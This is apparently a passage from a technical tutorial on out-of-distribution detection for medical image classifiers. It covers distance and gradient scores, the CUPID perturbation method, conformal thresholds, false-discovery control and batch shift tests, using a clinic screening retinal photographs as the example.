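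### Small samples, duplicate features and extreme examples

Scores that use a covariance matrix become unreliable when there are few examples per feature. Suppose a clinic has 2,048 training photographs and 512 uncorrelated features, each with a true variance of 1. Sampling error alone would make the estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25. The Mahalanobis distance would then count some directions nine times as much as others, even though their true variances are equal.

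Sampling error also makes new photographs look further away than training photographs. The average squared distance from a training photograph to its own class mean is always $d$, here 512. If the features are Gaussian, the average for new photographs from the same nine classes is about 690. This gap is several times the usual variation between photographs, so a threshold based on the training photographs would flag nearly every new patient. The clinic has to set the threshold on a separate calibration set.

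Sharing one covariance matrix among the classes reduces the error, because a class with a dozen photographs could never supply its own. Shrinkage, which adds a small constant to the diagonal and so acts as a prior, reduces it further. Kumar and colleagues use

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{reg}} = \Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance. In the two-class example the average is 2.125, so $\lambda = 0.1$ adds about 0.21 to both variances. The squared distance of (0, 3) drops from 36 to 19.5, while that of (3, 0) only drops from 2.25 to 2.14.

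Correlated features cause a related problem, because a small error in the estimated correlation can change the distance a lot. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they are nearly copies of each other. The point (1, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1, and (1, −1) has a squared distance of 200. If a small sample gave a correlation of 0.98 instead, the second squared distance would be 100. Ignoring correlations would give both points a squared distance of 2, which counts nearly the same deviation twice at (1, 1) and misses how unusual it is for the features to differ at (1, −1).

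*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the relative Mahalanobis distance as less effective in high dimensions because correlations are harder to estimate. A better covariance estimate can help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically instead of keeping it fixed. On four near OOD comparisons with a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798.

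Nearest-neighbour scores need no covariance matrix, but extreme training features can distort them. If nearly all training values of one feature lie between 0 and 2 but a few lie near 10, an OOD input with a value of 9 has close neighbours and looks in-distribution. Feature Bank Enhancement, the method of Liu and colleagues, limits the stored training values before the search. For each feature $j$, it computes the mean $\mu_j$ and a chosen percentile $b_j$ of the absolute deviations from that mean, then moves any stored value outside $[\mu_j - b_j,\ \mu_j + b_j]$ to the nearer end of that range. New inputs keep their original values. If the upper limit is 2, the input at 9 is now at least 7 away from every stored value.

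With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score missed 30.4% of nature photographs, and the change reduced this by 5.65 percentage points. It added less than five seconds to the 258-second run. The gain was much smaller for the Mahalanobis-based method. Liu and colleagues present the nature photographs as their near OOD test, but these were the easiest of the five sets for all five classifier-based scores they compared. The evidence that the method helps with difficult near OOD inputs is therefore weak.

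The limits also apply to each feature separately. With limits at the 95th percentile, about 5% of each feature's values change, so a training example with 2,048 features has about 100 altered values on average. Some of those values may distinguish a rare condition. Limiting them moves the dozen stored photographs towards the common conditions, and the next patient with the rare condition may then look unfamiliar. A clinic should check the false alarm rate for its rarest conditions before and after applying the limits.

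### Choosing a score

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance and its normalised version are starting points that need little computation. Comparing them with nearest neighbours can show whether the Gaussian assumption is causing errors. The table gives the main reasons to choose each score, where $m$ is the number of directions that ViM keeps.

| Score | Stored numbers | What it assumes | When to prefer it |
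|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | $Cd + d^2$ | Each class is roughly Gaussian, with the same covariance | Norms are stable, and shifts along shared directions matter |
| Relative Mahalanobis | $Cd + 2d^2$ | Shared directions contain mostly noise | New classes resemble known ones, and the features retain much irrelevant variation |
| Mahalanobis++ | $Cd + d^2$ | The direction of the features matters more than their norm | Norms vary widely within or between classes |
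| $k$-th nearest neighbour | $nd$ | Familiar inputs have at least $k$ similar training examples | Clusters have irregular shapes, and memory allows storing every example |
| ViM | $md$ | Unfamiliar inputs leave the main subspace or get low class scores | The training features occupy few dimensions, and speed matters |
| Kernel density | $nd$ | One bump width suits the whole feature space | Clusters have irregular shapes, and validation data can determine the width |
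| Three-part support score | $nd$, for $n$ calibration features | Sparse neighbours, low local rank and changes between layers indicate ignorance | Choosing between small and large models; OOD detection needs separate testing |
| Nearest neighbour with Feature Bank Enhancement | $nd$ | Extreme training values are misleading rather than informative | Stray training examples hide unfamiliar inputs, and rare conditions still pass after the change |

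## Measuring deviation with a learned perturbation

Distance scores compare a new photograph with stored statistics or examples of the training features. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) replaces this stored data with a small module trained to change a photograph's features as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. Whatever change in the prediction remains is the epistemic score. According to the paper's theory, this score combines the network's sensitivity with the input's deviation from the training manifold. The method detected some unfamiliar retinal photographs well, but the theory doesn't fully explain why.

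### Training the module

Suppose a trained network is split at some layer. The earlier layers turn a photograph into features $\phi$, and the remaining layers, written $F$, turn the features into a prediction $F(\phi)$. All these layers stay frozen. The module takes $\phi$ and returns an altered version $\phi'$. Its loss over $N$ training images is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{epis}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\lVert F(\phi_i)-F(\phi_i')\rVert_1-\lambda\lVert\phi_i'-\phi_i\rVert_1\Big],$$

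where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The loss penalises changes in the prediction and rewards changes in the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To score a new photograph, the module alters its features once and the remaining layers process both versions:

$$U(x)=\lVert F(\phi)-F(\phi')\rVert_1 .$$

If the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.2.

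A second branch of the module estimates aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a variance. It learns from the Gaussian loss that Kendall and Gal used, except that the error is the difference between the true label and the *perturbed* prediction. The two branches share their first layers and train together, with a weight of 0.009 on the aleatoric loss. Of the two losses, only the aleatoric one needs labels.

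Training the module took about 80 minutes on one graphics card. Scoring the test images took 10 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for dropout sampling with ten runs. A Mahalanobis detector would need only one pass over the training images and no training of its own.

The loss has no minimum, because the reward for changing the features can grow without limit, while the penalty for changing the prediction can't exceed 2 when there are two labels. Xu and Fan set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the retinal images, so a perturbation whose absolute changes add up to more than 200 always gives a lower loss than no perturbation, even if it reverses the diagnosis. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, the last feature map of a ResNet-18 has $512\times16\times16=131{,}072$ entries, so an average absolute change of about 0.0015 per entry is enough.

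To prevent such runaway perturbations, Xu and Fan start the module close to the identity, where $\phi'=\phi$. Training can still move it away from there, though the small learning rate and the limit of 15 epochs probably help. The meaning of $\lambda$ depends on whether the code sums or averages over the entries, which is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

### Sensitivity, deviation and direction

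For a small perturbation $\Delta=\phi'-\phi$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$U(x)\approx\lVert J\Delta\rVert_1 ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the features. Xu and Fan summarise this as "sensitivity × deviation". They write that misclassified in-distribution images often have high sensitivity, while OOD images have abnormally large deviation.

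They define "deviation" as the size of the perturbation, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$, which they take to reflect the distance from the training manifold. But perturbation size measures how far an input is from its own altered copy, whereas feature deviation measures how far it is from the training features. If a module moved every input by 5 units, the dog and an ordinary retina would have the same perturbation size.

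The product also leaves out direction. For a single output with gradient $g$, the change is

$$g^\top\Delta=\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where the norms are ordinary lengths and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If the gradient is (2, 0) and the perturbation is (0, 5), the output does not change, although the product of the lengths is 10. With a perturbation of (5, 0), the output changes by the full 10. The product of norms is therefore only an upper bound on the score.

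Training tends to widen the gap between the score and this bound. The module's loss is lowest when perturbations are large but hardly affect the output, which happens when they are nearly orthogonal to the gradient. A familiar image can therefore have a low score even though its sensitivity and perturbation size are both high.

The effect of direction is easy to calculate for the retinal experiments, because Xu and Fan placed the module after the last block of a ResNet-18. The remaining layers average each of the 512 channels over the image and apply one linear layer. With two labels, the probability of glaucoma is $p=s(z)$, where $z=u^\top a+b$, $a$ contains the 512 averages, $u$ is the difference between the two labels' weights and $b$ is a bias. If the module changes the averages by $\delta$, the score is

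$$U(x)=2\,\big|s(z+u^\top\delta)-s(z)\big|\approx 2p(1-p)\,\lvert u^\top\delta\rvert .$$

Only one of the 131,072 directions in the feature map affects this score, and it is the same direction for every photograph. A module that learned to avoid that direction completely could make huge perturbations without changing any prediction. It would satisfy both aims of the epistemic loss, but every input, including the dog, would score 0. With the module at this layer, detection works only because training does not reach this solution.

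The sensitivity in this formula depends only on the classifier's confidence and a constant. If $u^\top\delta=0.1$, the score is about 0.05 for a photograph with $p=0.5$ but 0.002 for one with $p=0.99$. A blurred optic disc that leaves the classifier undecided can therefore get a high "epistemic" score, while an unfamiliar image with a confident diagnosis needs a much larger $u^\top\delta$ to score as high. Comparing the score with the classifier's highest probability would show how much the module adds, but Xu and Fan did not include this comparison.

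### Two readings of a large perturbation

The main text of *CUPID* associates a large perturbation with an out-of-distribution input, but in the appendix, Xu and Fan argue that the network is epistemically confident about an input if a large perturbation leaves the output nearly unchanged. Taken at face value, these claims would lead to opposite rankings of the same two photographs.

In the appendix, Xu and Fan also argue for the main text's reading. They consider the largest perturbation that preserves the output and show that some change in the network's weights would have the same effect. They conclude that the perturbation can stand in for uncertainty about the weights. But a weight change of zero also preserves the output, so it satisfies the condition to within the allowed tolerance. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a large perturbation requires any uncertainty about the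 weights.

An interpretation that goes beyond Xu and Fan's claims can reconcile the two readings. The module learns to preserve the output only on training features, so the learned rule may fail on unfamiliar features and change the prediction. A large perturbation would then indicate familiar features if the output stayed stable and unfamiliar features if it did not.

Suppose that the output is simply the first of two features, and that the two features are always equal in training. Consider a module that computes

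$$\phi'=\big(\phi_1+k(\phi_2-\phi_1),\ \phi_2+5\big).$$

On training inputs, $\phi_2-\phi_1=0$, so the output stays the same for any $k$. For an unfamiliar input with features (1, 4), the output changes by $3k$, so the detector's score is 3 if $k=1$ and 0 if $k=0$. The training data cannot determine $k$, so its value depends on the module's architecture and starting weights.

Random network distillation, an established method, relies on a similar failure. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) describes a version in which a predictor network learns to match a fixed, randomly initialised network on the training data. On unfamiliar inputs the two networks' outputs tend to differ, and the size of the difference measures epistemic uncertainty. The predictor has to learn an arbitrary function, so it is unlikely to match it everywhere. CUPID's module, however, could preserve the output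 everywhere by leaving the features unchanged, so it is less certain to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests on retinal photographs

Xu and Fan trained the classifier on GLV2, a balanced set of fundus photographs with and without referable glaucoma (glaucoma that warrants sending the patient to a specialist). It had 8,000 training images and 770 test images. They used PAPILA, ACRIMA and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. PAPILA contains 488 fundus photographs that are darker, redder and lower in contrast, and resizing distorted them. ACRIMA contains 705 fundus photographs cropped around the optic disc. The table shows the mean AUROC and standard deviation over three runs.

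| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.877 ± 0.032 | 0.978 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.054 |
| CUPID, epistemic, without the deviation reward | 0.839 ± 0.017 | 0.977 ± 0.006 | 0.875 ± 0.024 |
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.379 ± 0.027 | 0.717 ± 0.029 | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.733 ± 0.002 | 0.869 ± 0.003 | 0.887 ± 0.004 |
| IGRUE (reconstruction error) | 0.636 ± 0.114 | 0.941 ± 0.008 | 0.978 ± 0.005 |

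The epistemic score was the best of the tested methods on both fundus datasets. It beat dropout sampling by a large margin on PAPILA and ACRIMA, but by only 0.011 on CIFAR-10. Dropout was also a fairly weak baseline, because Xu and Fan applied it only at the end of the network and switched off just 3% of the units.

The table has no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour baseline, although both can run on the same frozen features. PAPILA's colour and contrast and ACRIMA's cropping may well change those features enough for a simple distance score to detect the shift. Without the comparison, a clinic can't tell whether 80 minutes of extra training would improve on a distance score.

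The fundus datasets also involve the same disease as the training data, so they test mainly for covariate shift. The experiments do not include a tenth disease, which would be a harder test. Xu and Fan give no diagnostic accuracy for PAPILA or ACRIMA. A clinic that wants to catch wrong diagnoses would need to know whether the classifier got the flagged photographs wrong.

The aleatoric score did worse than chance on PAPILA, because it tended to be lower for PAPILA photographs than for GLV2 ones, but it was the best score in the table on CIFAR-10. Xu and Fan suggest that the score responds to regions of feature space that are both underrepresented and unpredictable. A simpler explanation is that this learned noise estimate, like Kendall and Gal's, extrapolates unreliably. A clinic would not know in advance which of the two CUPID scores to trust for an unfamiliar image.

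### How much the deviation reward contributes

Removing the reward for changing the features left most of the performance intact. On PAPILA, AUROC fell by 0.038 with a standard error of about 0.02, which is weak evidence of a real drop given only three runs per version. The difference was 0.001 on ACRIMA, and the difference of 0.023 on CIFAR-10 was smaller than its standard error. These results are consistent with the score working mainly because the learned perturbation fails to preserve the output on unfamiliar features, since the version without the reward is still trained to preserve it.

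The classifier's accuracy did not vary between runs, so the runs probably shared a single frozen classifier. If so, the standard deviations include only variation in the module. Krumpl and colleagues found that the training recipe affects results, so another hospital's results could differ by much more than the standard deviations in the table.

The size of the reward strongly affected results on unfamiliar images. With $\lambda=0.001$, the epistemic AUROCs were 0.836, 0.975 and 0.896, close to the results without any reward. With $\lambda=0.02$, they fell to 0.802, 0.904 and 0.528, and the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.293. At least one of those three runs must have done worse than chance at separating everyday objects from retinas. Xu and Fan call the method generally robust to $\lambda$, which is fair for their misclassification tests but not for this test.

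They also cite the OOD results as their reason for using $\lambda = 0.01$ as the default. The headline figures therefore come from the same datasets used to justify this default, so they may be somewhat optimistic. A clinic could avoid this by setting $\lambda$ on one kind of unfamiliar image and reporting results on another.

Training the two branches together had a larger effect than the deviation reward. When Xu and Fan removed the aleatoric branch, the epistemic AUROC on PAPILA fell from 0.877 to 0.771. They attribute this to the shared layers, which learn to separate meaningful shifts from noise. The aleatoric loss may also affect the perturbation directly, because it rewards perturbed predictions that are closer to the true label. In that case the score partly measures disagreement between the classifier and a slightly corrected version of itself. The formula "sensitivity × deviation"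 doesn't reflect either effect.

Xu and Fan do not directly test the claim that OOD images have abnormally large deviation, because they never tabulate the perturbation size by itself for in-distribution and OOD images. The closest they come is a picture from an experiment on image super-resolution, in which a network produces a sharper version of a small image. The picture shows that the original and altered features differ mostly at edges and textures. Removing the reward during training does not test the claim directly either, because the module can still change the features and the score still measures only the output.

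A simple, direct test would be to record the sensitivity, the perturbation size and the angle between the gradient and the perturbation for each image, then compute an AUROC for each of the three measures. If the perturbation size alone separated the groups, that would support Xu and Fan's explanation. If the angle accounted for most of the separation, that would support the interpretation based on failed output preservation.

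### The choice of layer

Xu and Fan also placed the module after the second, third and fourth stages of the ResNet-18. They tested how well the scores identified misclassified images in GLV2 and in HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven diagnoses. The table shows the AUROC for this task.

| Position | GLV2, epistemic | GLV2, aleatoric | HAM10000, epistemic | HAM10000, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
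| After stage 2 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 0.749 |
| After stage 3 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.751 |
| After stage 4 | 0.769 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.769 |

The aleatoric score improved towards the output, while the epistemic score was better at earlier layers. An earlier module has several nonlinear layers after it, so the directions that preserve the output differ from image to image. The module therefore can't use the same directions for every image, which may be why its epistemic score was more informative.

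Other measures make the pattern less clear. When Xu and Fan set aside the most uncertain skin images and tracked the error on the rest, stage 2 gave the worst epistemic result of the three (0.058, against 0.045 and 0.047, where lower is better). The introduction to *CUPID* also describes the final layers as particularly informative about epistemic uncertainty, which fits poorly with the AUROCs. Results also differed by position in a super-resolution network, where the epistemic score correlated better with the error when measured before the enlarging step (0.416) than after it (0.258).

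None of these experiments compared layers on OOD images. The main OOD results come from a module placed after stage 4, and an earlier position could do better or worse.

### The gradient theory behind CUPID

CUPID's theory builds on *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024), which estimates epistemic uncertainty from one trained network without any training data. Wang and Ji reason that the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights shows how much the weights would have to change to represent an input properly, so it should be close to zero for a familiar input and large for an unfamiliar one.

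Their score, REGrad, adds up the gradients for all labels:

$$U_{\mathrm{REGrad}}(x)=\sum_c\sqrt{p_c}\;\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_c\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights and $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. They give later layers more influence by multiplying each layer's gradient norm by $e^{0.3l}$, where $l$ is the layer's position. In a network with 18 layers, the last counts about 164 times as much as the first. They also average the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input to reduce random spikes.

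Gradients vanish on familiar inputs only under narrow conditions. Wang and Ji prove that the gradient of a label's log-probability is zero at an input if there are unlimited training examples around it, all with that label, and the network fits them optimally. The gradient is zero because changing the weights cannot reduce the training loss on an example the network already fits perfectly. The proof does not apply to the blurred photographs that are equally likely to show glaucoma or a healthy eye. For these, the correct prediction is 50–50 and the gradient for each label remains large.

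The gradient of the raw output generally does not vanish either. In the model $f(x)=wx$, the derivative of the output with respect to $w$ is $x$, so at $x=2$ it equals 2 however well the model fits. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that, in theory, the output gradients of very wide networks stay close to their initial values throughout training. Xu and Fan nevertheless apply Wang and Ji's result to the network's output in general. Their own sensitivity term is also a gradient with respect to features, not weights.

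Wang and Ji's theory also contains an internal conflict. Another of their propositions approximates the distribution of plausible weights, and its proof inverts the Fisher information, the average of the outer products of the log-probability gradients. If all those gradients were zero on the training distribution, the Fisher information would be zero and have no inverse.

Whether unfamiliar inputs have larger or smaller gradients also depends on which quantity is differentiated. Three scores have simple formulas when the gradient is taken with respect to the last layer's weights in a two-label classifier. Two of these are ExGrad, which averages the gradient norms for each label, weighted by the label's predicted probability, and GradNorm, which first averages the log-probabilities with equal weight on each label and then takes the gradient.

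| Score | Last-layer value | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGrad | $2\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\lVert\phi\rVert$ | $0.71\lVert\phi\rVert$ | $0.03\lVert\phi\rVert$ |
| GradNorm | $\sqrt2\,\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$ | $0$ | $0.69\lVert\phi\rVert$ |
| REGrad | $2\big[\sqrt p\,(1-p)^2+\sqrt{1-p}\,p^2\big]\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ | $0.71\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ | $0.20\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ |

ExGrad is high when the classifier is undecided, whereas GradNorm is high when it is confident. ExGrad, GradNorm and REGrad also all grow with the norm of the features, so in a network where unfamiliar inputs have small norms, their small norms make them look familiar under ExGrad and REGrad.

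Experiments show the same dependence. When Wang and Ji treated a large GradNorm as a sign of an unfamiliar input, its AUROC was between 0.106 and 0.275 on all eight pairs of datasets. The in-distribution images therefore had the larger gradients, and reversing the score would have given 0.725 to 0.894. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) notes that GradNorm's inventors read a large value as a sign of in-distribution data. But it used a different loss and took the gradient with respect to learnable text prompts, and found larger gradients for images of unknown classes. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) also cites earlier work in which gradients were larger and more erratic on OOD images.

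*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) approximates the epistemic variance of a predicted probability as $g^\top\operatorname{Cov}[\theta]\,g$, where $g$ is the probability's gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$. This is proportional to the squared gradient norm only if the covariance is isotropic, meaning that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. In Bayesian linear regression, $g$ is the feature vector $\phi$, so the isotropic version measures only the length of $\phi$ and ignores which directions the training data covered.

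Wang and Ji justify isotropy by noting that the covariance shrinks to zero as the training set grows. But the covariance can shrink without becoming isotropic. In the earlier example with a common and a rare feature direction, the variances with a vanishing prior and $\sigma^2=1$ are $1/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, so the variance along the rare direction stays a thousand times larger however large $n$ becomes.

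Grünefeld and colleagues defend isotropy as a practical choice when the training data are unavailable. They fine-tuned a text classifier on twenty newsgroups and compared several covariance estimates with one based on all the topics. The isotropic version preserved the uncertainty ranking better (rank correlation 0.979) than estimates from any single group of topics (0.920 to 0.962). But on a small synthetic problem, its uncertainty peaked along the class boundaries. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs high uncertainty away from the training data, including in regions that may be far from any class boundary.

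Despite the weak premise, Wang and Ji's full method had a higher AUROC than prediction entropy on all eight pairs. The gain was only 0.005 to 0.035 on the six pairs with networks trained on digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10. It was much larger for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.881 on house numbers and from 0.423 to 0.791 on scenes. The last-layer Laplace approximation, which uses the training data, scored 0.801 and 0.765 on the same two pairs. Gradients can therefore provide useful information beyond the probabilities, even though their size is not a general measure of ignorance. Wang and Ji did not compare their method with distance scores, which, unlike their method, need the training data. A hospital that still has its training images should therefore run that comparison itself.

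## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

A feature score ranks photographs from familiar to unfamiliar, but a clinic still has to decide how high a score must be before someone acts on it. The clinic can set this threshold using only ordinary photographs. It needs a separate test that includes unfamiliar photographs to measure how many of them the threshold catches.

### From a score to a false-alarm rate

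The threshold comes from a calibration set, which consists of in-distribution examples that played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ calibration photographs from the clinic where the detector will run. Do not use them to train the network, fit the score or choose between scores.
2. Score them with the finished detector and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of ordinary photographs that the clinic is willing to flag.
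4. Take the score at position $\alpha(n+1)$ in the sorted list, rounded down, and flag any new photograph that scores above it.

With 999 calibration photographs and a tolerated rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score. The conformal p-value puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the calibration scores and $s(x)$ is the score of a new photograph, then

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

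If 9 of the 999 calibration photographs score at least as high as the new photograph, the new photograph's p-value is $(1+9)/1{,}000=0.01$. Flagging every photograph with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives the same decisions as the threshold above. The 1 in the numerator counts the new photograph itself, so the p-value is never zero.

The method requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration photographs and the new one is equally likely. The new photograph is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks (ignoring ties), so its chance of ranking in the top 50 is 5%. This holds however the network computes the score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that can add this calibration step to a detector already in use.

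The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary photographs but does not ensure that the detector catches any shifted ones. A detector that gave every photograph a random score would also have valid p-values, and it would flag 5% of retina photographs and the same share of dog photographs.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set, because an unlucky set makes the rate too high for as long as it is used. The true rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 calibration photographs and about 2.2 points for 99.

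A stricter cut-off protects against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for the cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of keeping the rate below 5%, the clinic would flag p-values of at most 0.041 with 999 calibration photographs and at most 0.02 with 99. Small calibration sets also limit how strict a detector can be. The smallest possible p-value with 99 photographs is 0.01, so a clinic that tolerates only one false alarm per thousand needs at least 999 photographs.

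The guarantee also does not hold separately for each group of patients, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes for sub-populations in general. If 1% of patients have the rare condition with a dozen training photographs, the detector could flag all of those patients and still meet the overall target of 5% by flagging about 4% of everyone else. The clinic should therefore count false alarms for each condition, although 999 calibration photographs would contain only about ten of the rare one.

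Exchangeability fails if the camera has changed since the calibration photographs were taken, or if they come from a different mix of patients. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect* suggests checking that p-values on ordinary data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If specialists confirm 200 recent photographs as ordinary, about 20 should have a p-value of at most 0.1. A count of 45 would be strong evidence that the calibration set is out of date.

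Repeated measurements also violate exchangeability. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Similarly, if a clinic takes two photographs of each patient, a 5% false alarm rate per photograph can mean false alarms for up to 10% of patients. Using each patient's highest score for both calibration and testing solves this.

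Unfamiliar photographs that get into the calibration set usually make the detector less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why standard p-values then become conservative. For example, if 10 of the 999 calibration photographs are unfamiliar and score high, a new photograph that scores above the 989 genuine ones but below those 10 has a p-value of 0.011, so a 1% threshold would miss it. Someone should check the highest-scoring calibration photographs before using the set, but remove only those that clearly don't belong, because removing ordinary photographs for scoring high would cause extra false alarms.

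### How many alarms are right

A false-alarm rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of alarms are right. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are OOD and that the detector catches 95% of them. It raises 95 correct alarms, but 5% of the 9,900 ordinary photographs add another 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or 16%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

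$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If a specialist spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 590 takes about 49 hours, including about 41 hours on ordinary photographs. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that many false alarms can lead to alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

The clinic can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar photographs. Suppose in-distribution and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the rates above. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce detection from 95% to about 83%. The detector would then raise 182 alarms, of which 83, or 46%, would be correct. It would raise 396 fewer false alarms and miss 12 more unfamiliar photographs, so the change is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 33 times as harmful as a false alarm.

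Another option is to directly control the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$. The procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this works on average even though all the p-values share one calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space-shuttle sensor data with $q$ set to 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

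If the calibration set is too small, the procedure may raise no alarms. With 10,000 test photographs and a target of 10%, it flags the $k$ photographs with the smallest p-values only if the $k$-th smallest is at most $k/100{,}000$. With 999 calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so at least 100 test photographs must score above the whole calibration set before the procedure raises an alarm. About ten ordinary photographs will do so by chance. If only 60 of the 100 OOD photographs also do, the total is about 70 and the procedure raises no alarms. With 9,999 calibration photographs, ten test photographs above the whole calibration set would be enough.

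The procedure also needs all the p-values at once, so it suits an overnight review better than a decision during an appointment. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for inputs that arrive one at a time are more conservative.

### One photograph or a whole batch

Some shifts are too small to detect reliably from a single photograph. Suppose a new camera raises the mean score by half a standard deviation and the scores follow a normal distribution. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only 12.6% of the new photographs. But the average score of 100 independent photographs has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the same shift is five standard errors. A test of the average at the 5% level would detect it more than 99.9% of the time.

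This calculation assumes that the scores are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because one technician took all the photographs on one day, the standard error rises to 0.33 standard deviations and the shift is only 1.5 standard errors. A batch test is also poor at finding a few unusual photographs among many ordinary ones. If only a tenth of the 100 photographs come from the new camera, the mean shifts by half a standard error.

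A batch test must also allow for chance variation in the calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, assumes that the p-values are independent, but here they all depend on the same calibration set. If its scores are unusually low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. A two-sample test avoids this problem because it compares the batch with the calibration set and treats both as random samples.

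In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many ways to run such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They altered the test images with noise, rotation and other changes, then looked for differences from unaltered images. The best method overall used the probabilities from an ordinary classifier. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of probabilities. With ten classes, the method raised an alarm if any p-value was below $0.05/10=0.005$. The table shows how often it detected a shift, averaged over many kinds of shift.

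| Share of images altered | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The size of the shift mattered even more. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. For these rates, 5% is a more relevant baseline than the 50% that Rabanser and colleagues treat as chance, because a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on unshifted data at most 5% of the time.

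A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other side. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

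To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the images that the second one most confidently identified as new. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. But it measures accuracy on the most unusual images, so it may overstate the drop in accuracy on typical images.

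### Responding to an alarm

When a single photograph triggers an alarm, the system can abstain, meaning it withholds its diagnosis. If the cause is blur or poor lighting, a technician can retake the photograph while the patient is still there. If the second photograph also triggers an alarm, a specialist should look at it. Referral works only if specialists have time for the expected number of alarms, so the clinic should work out that number before choosing the false-alarm rate.

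The clinic can also save the flagged photographs, have specialists label them and add the suitable ones to the next training set. These labels show what share of alarms are right, but not what the detector missed. In the example with 590 alarms, 5 OOD photographs remain among the 9,410 that raised no alarm. A random check of 500 of those would find at least one of the 5 only about a quarter of the time. The clinic can therefore hardly measure the detection rate during normal use and has to test the detector deliberately.

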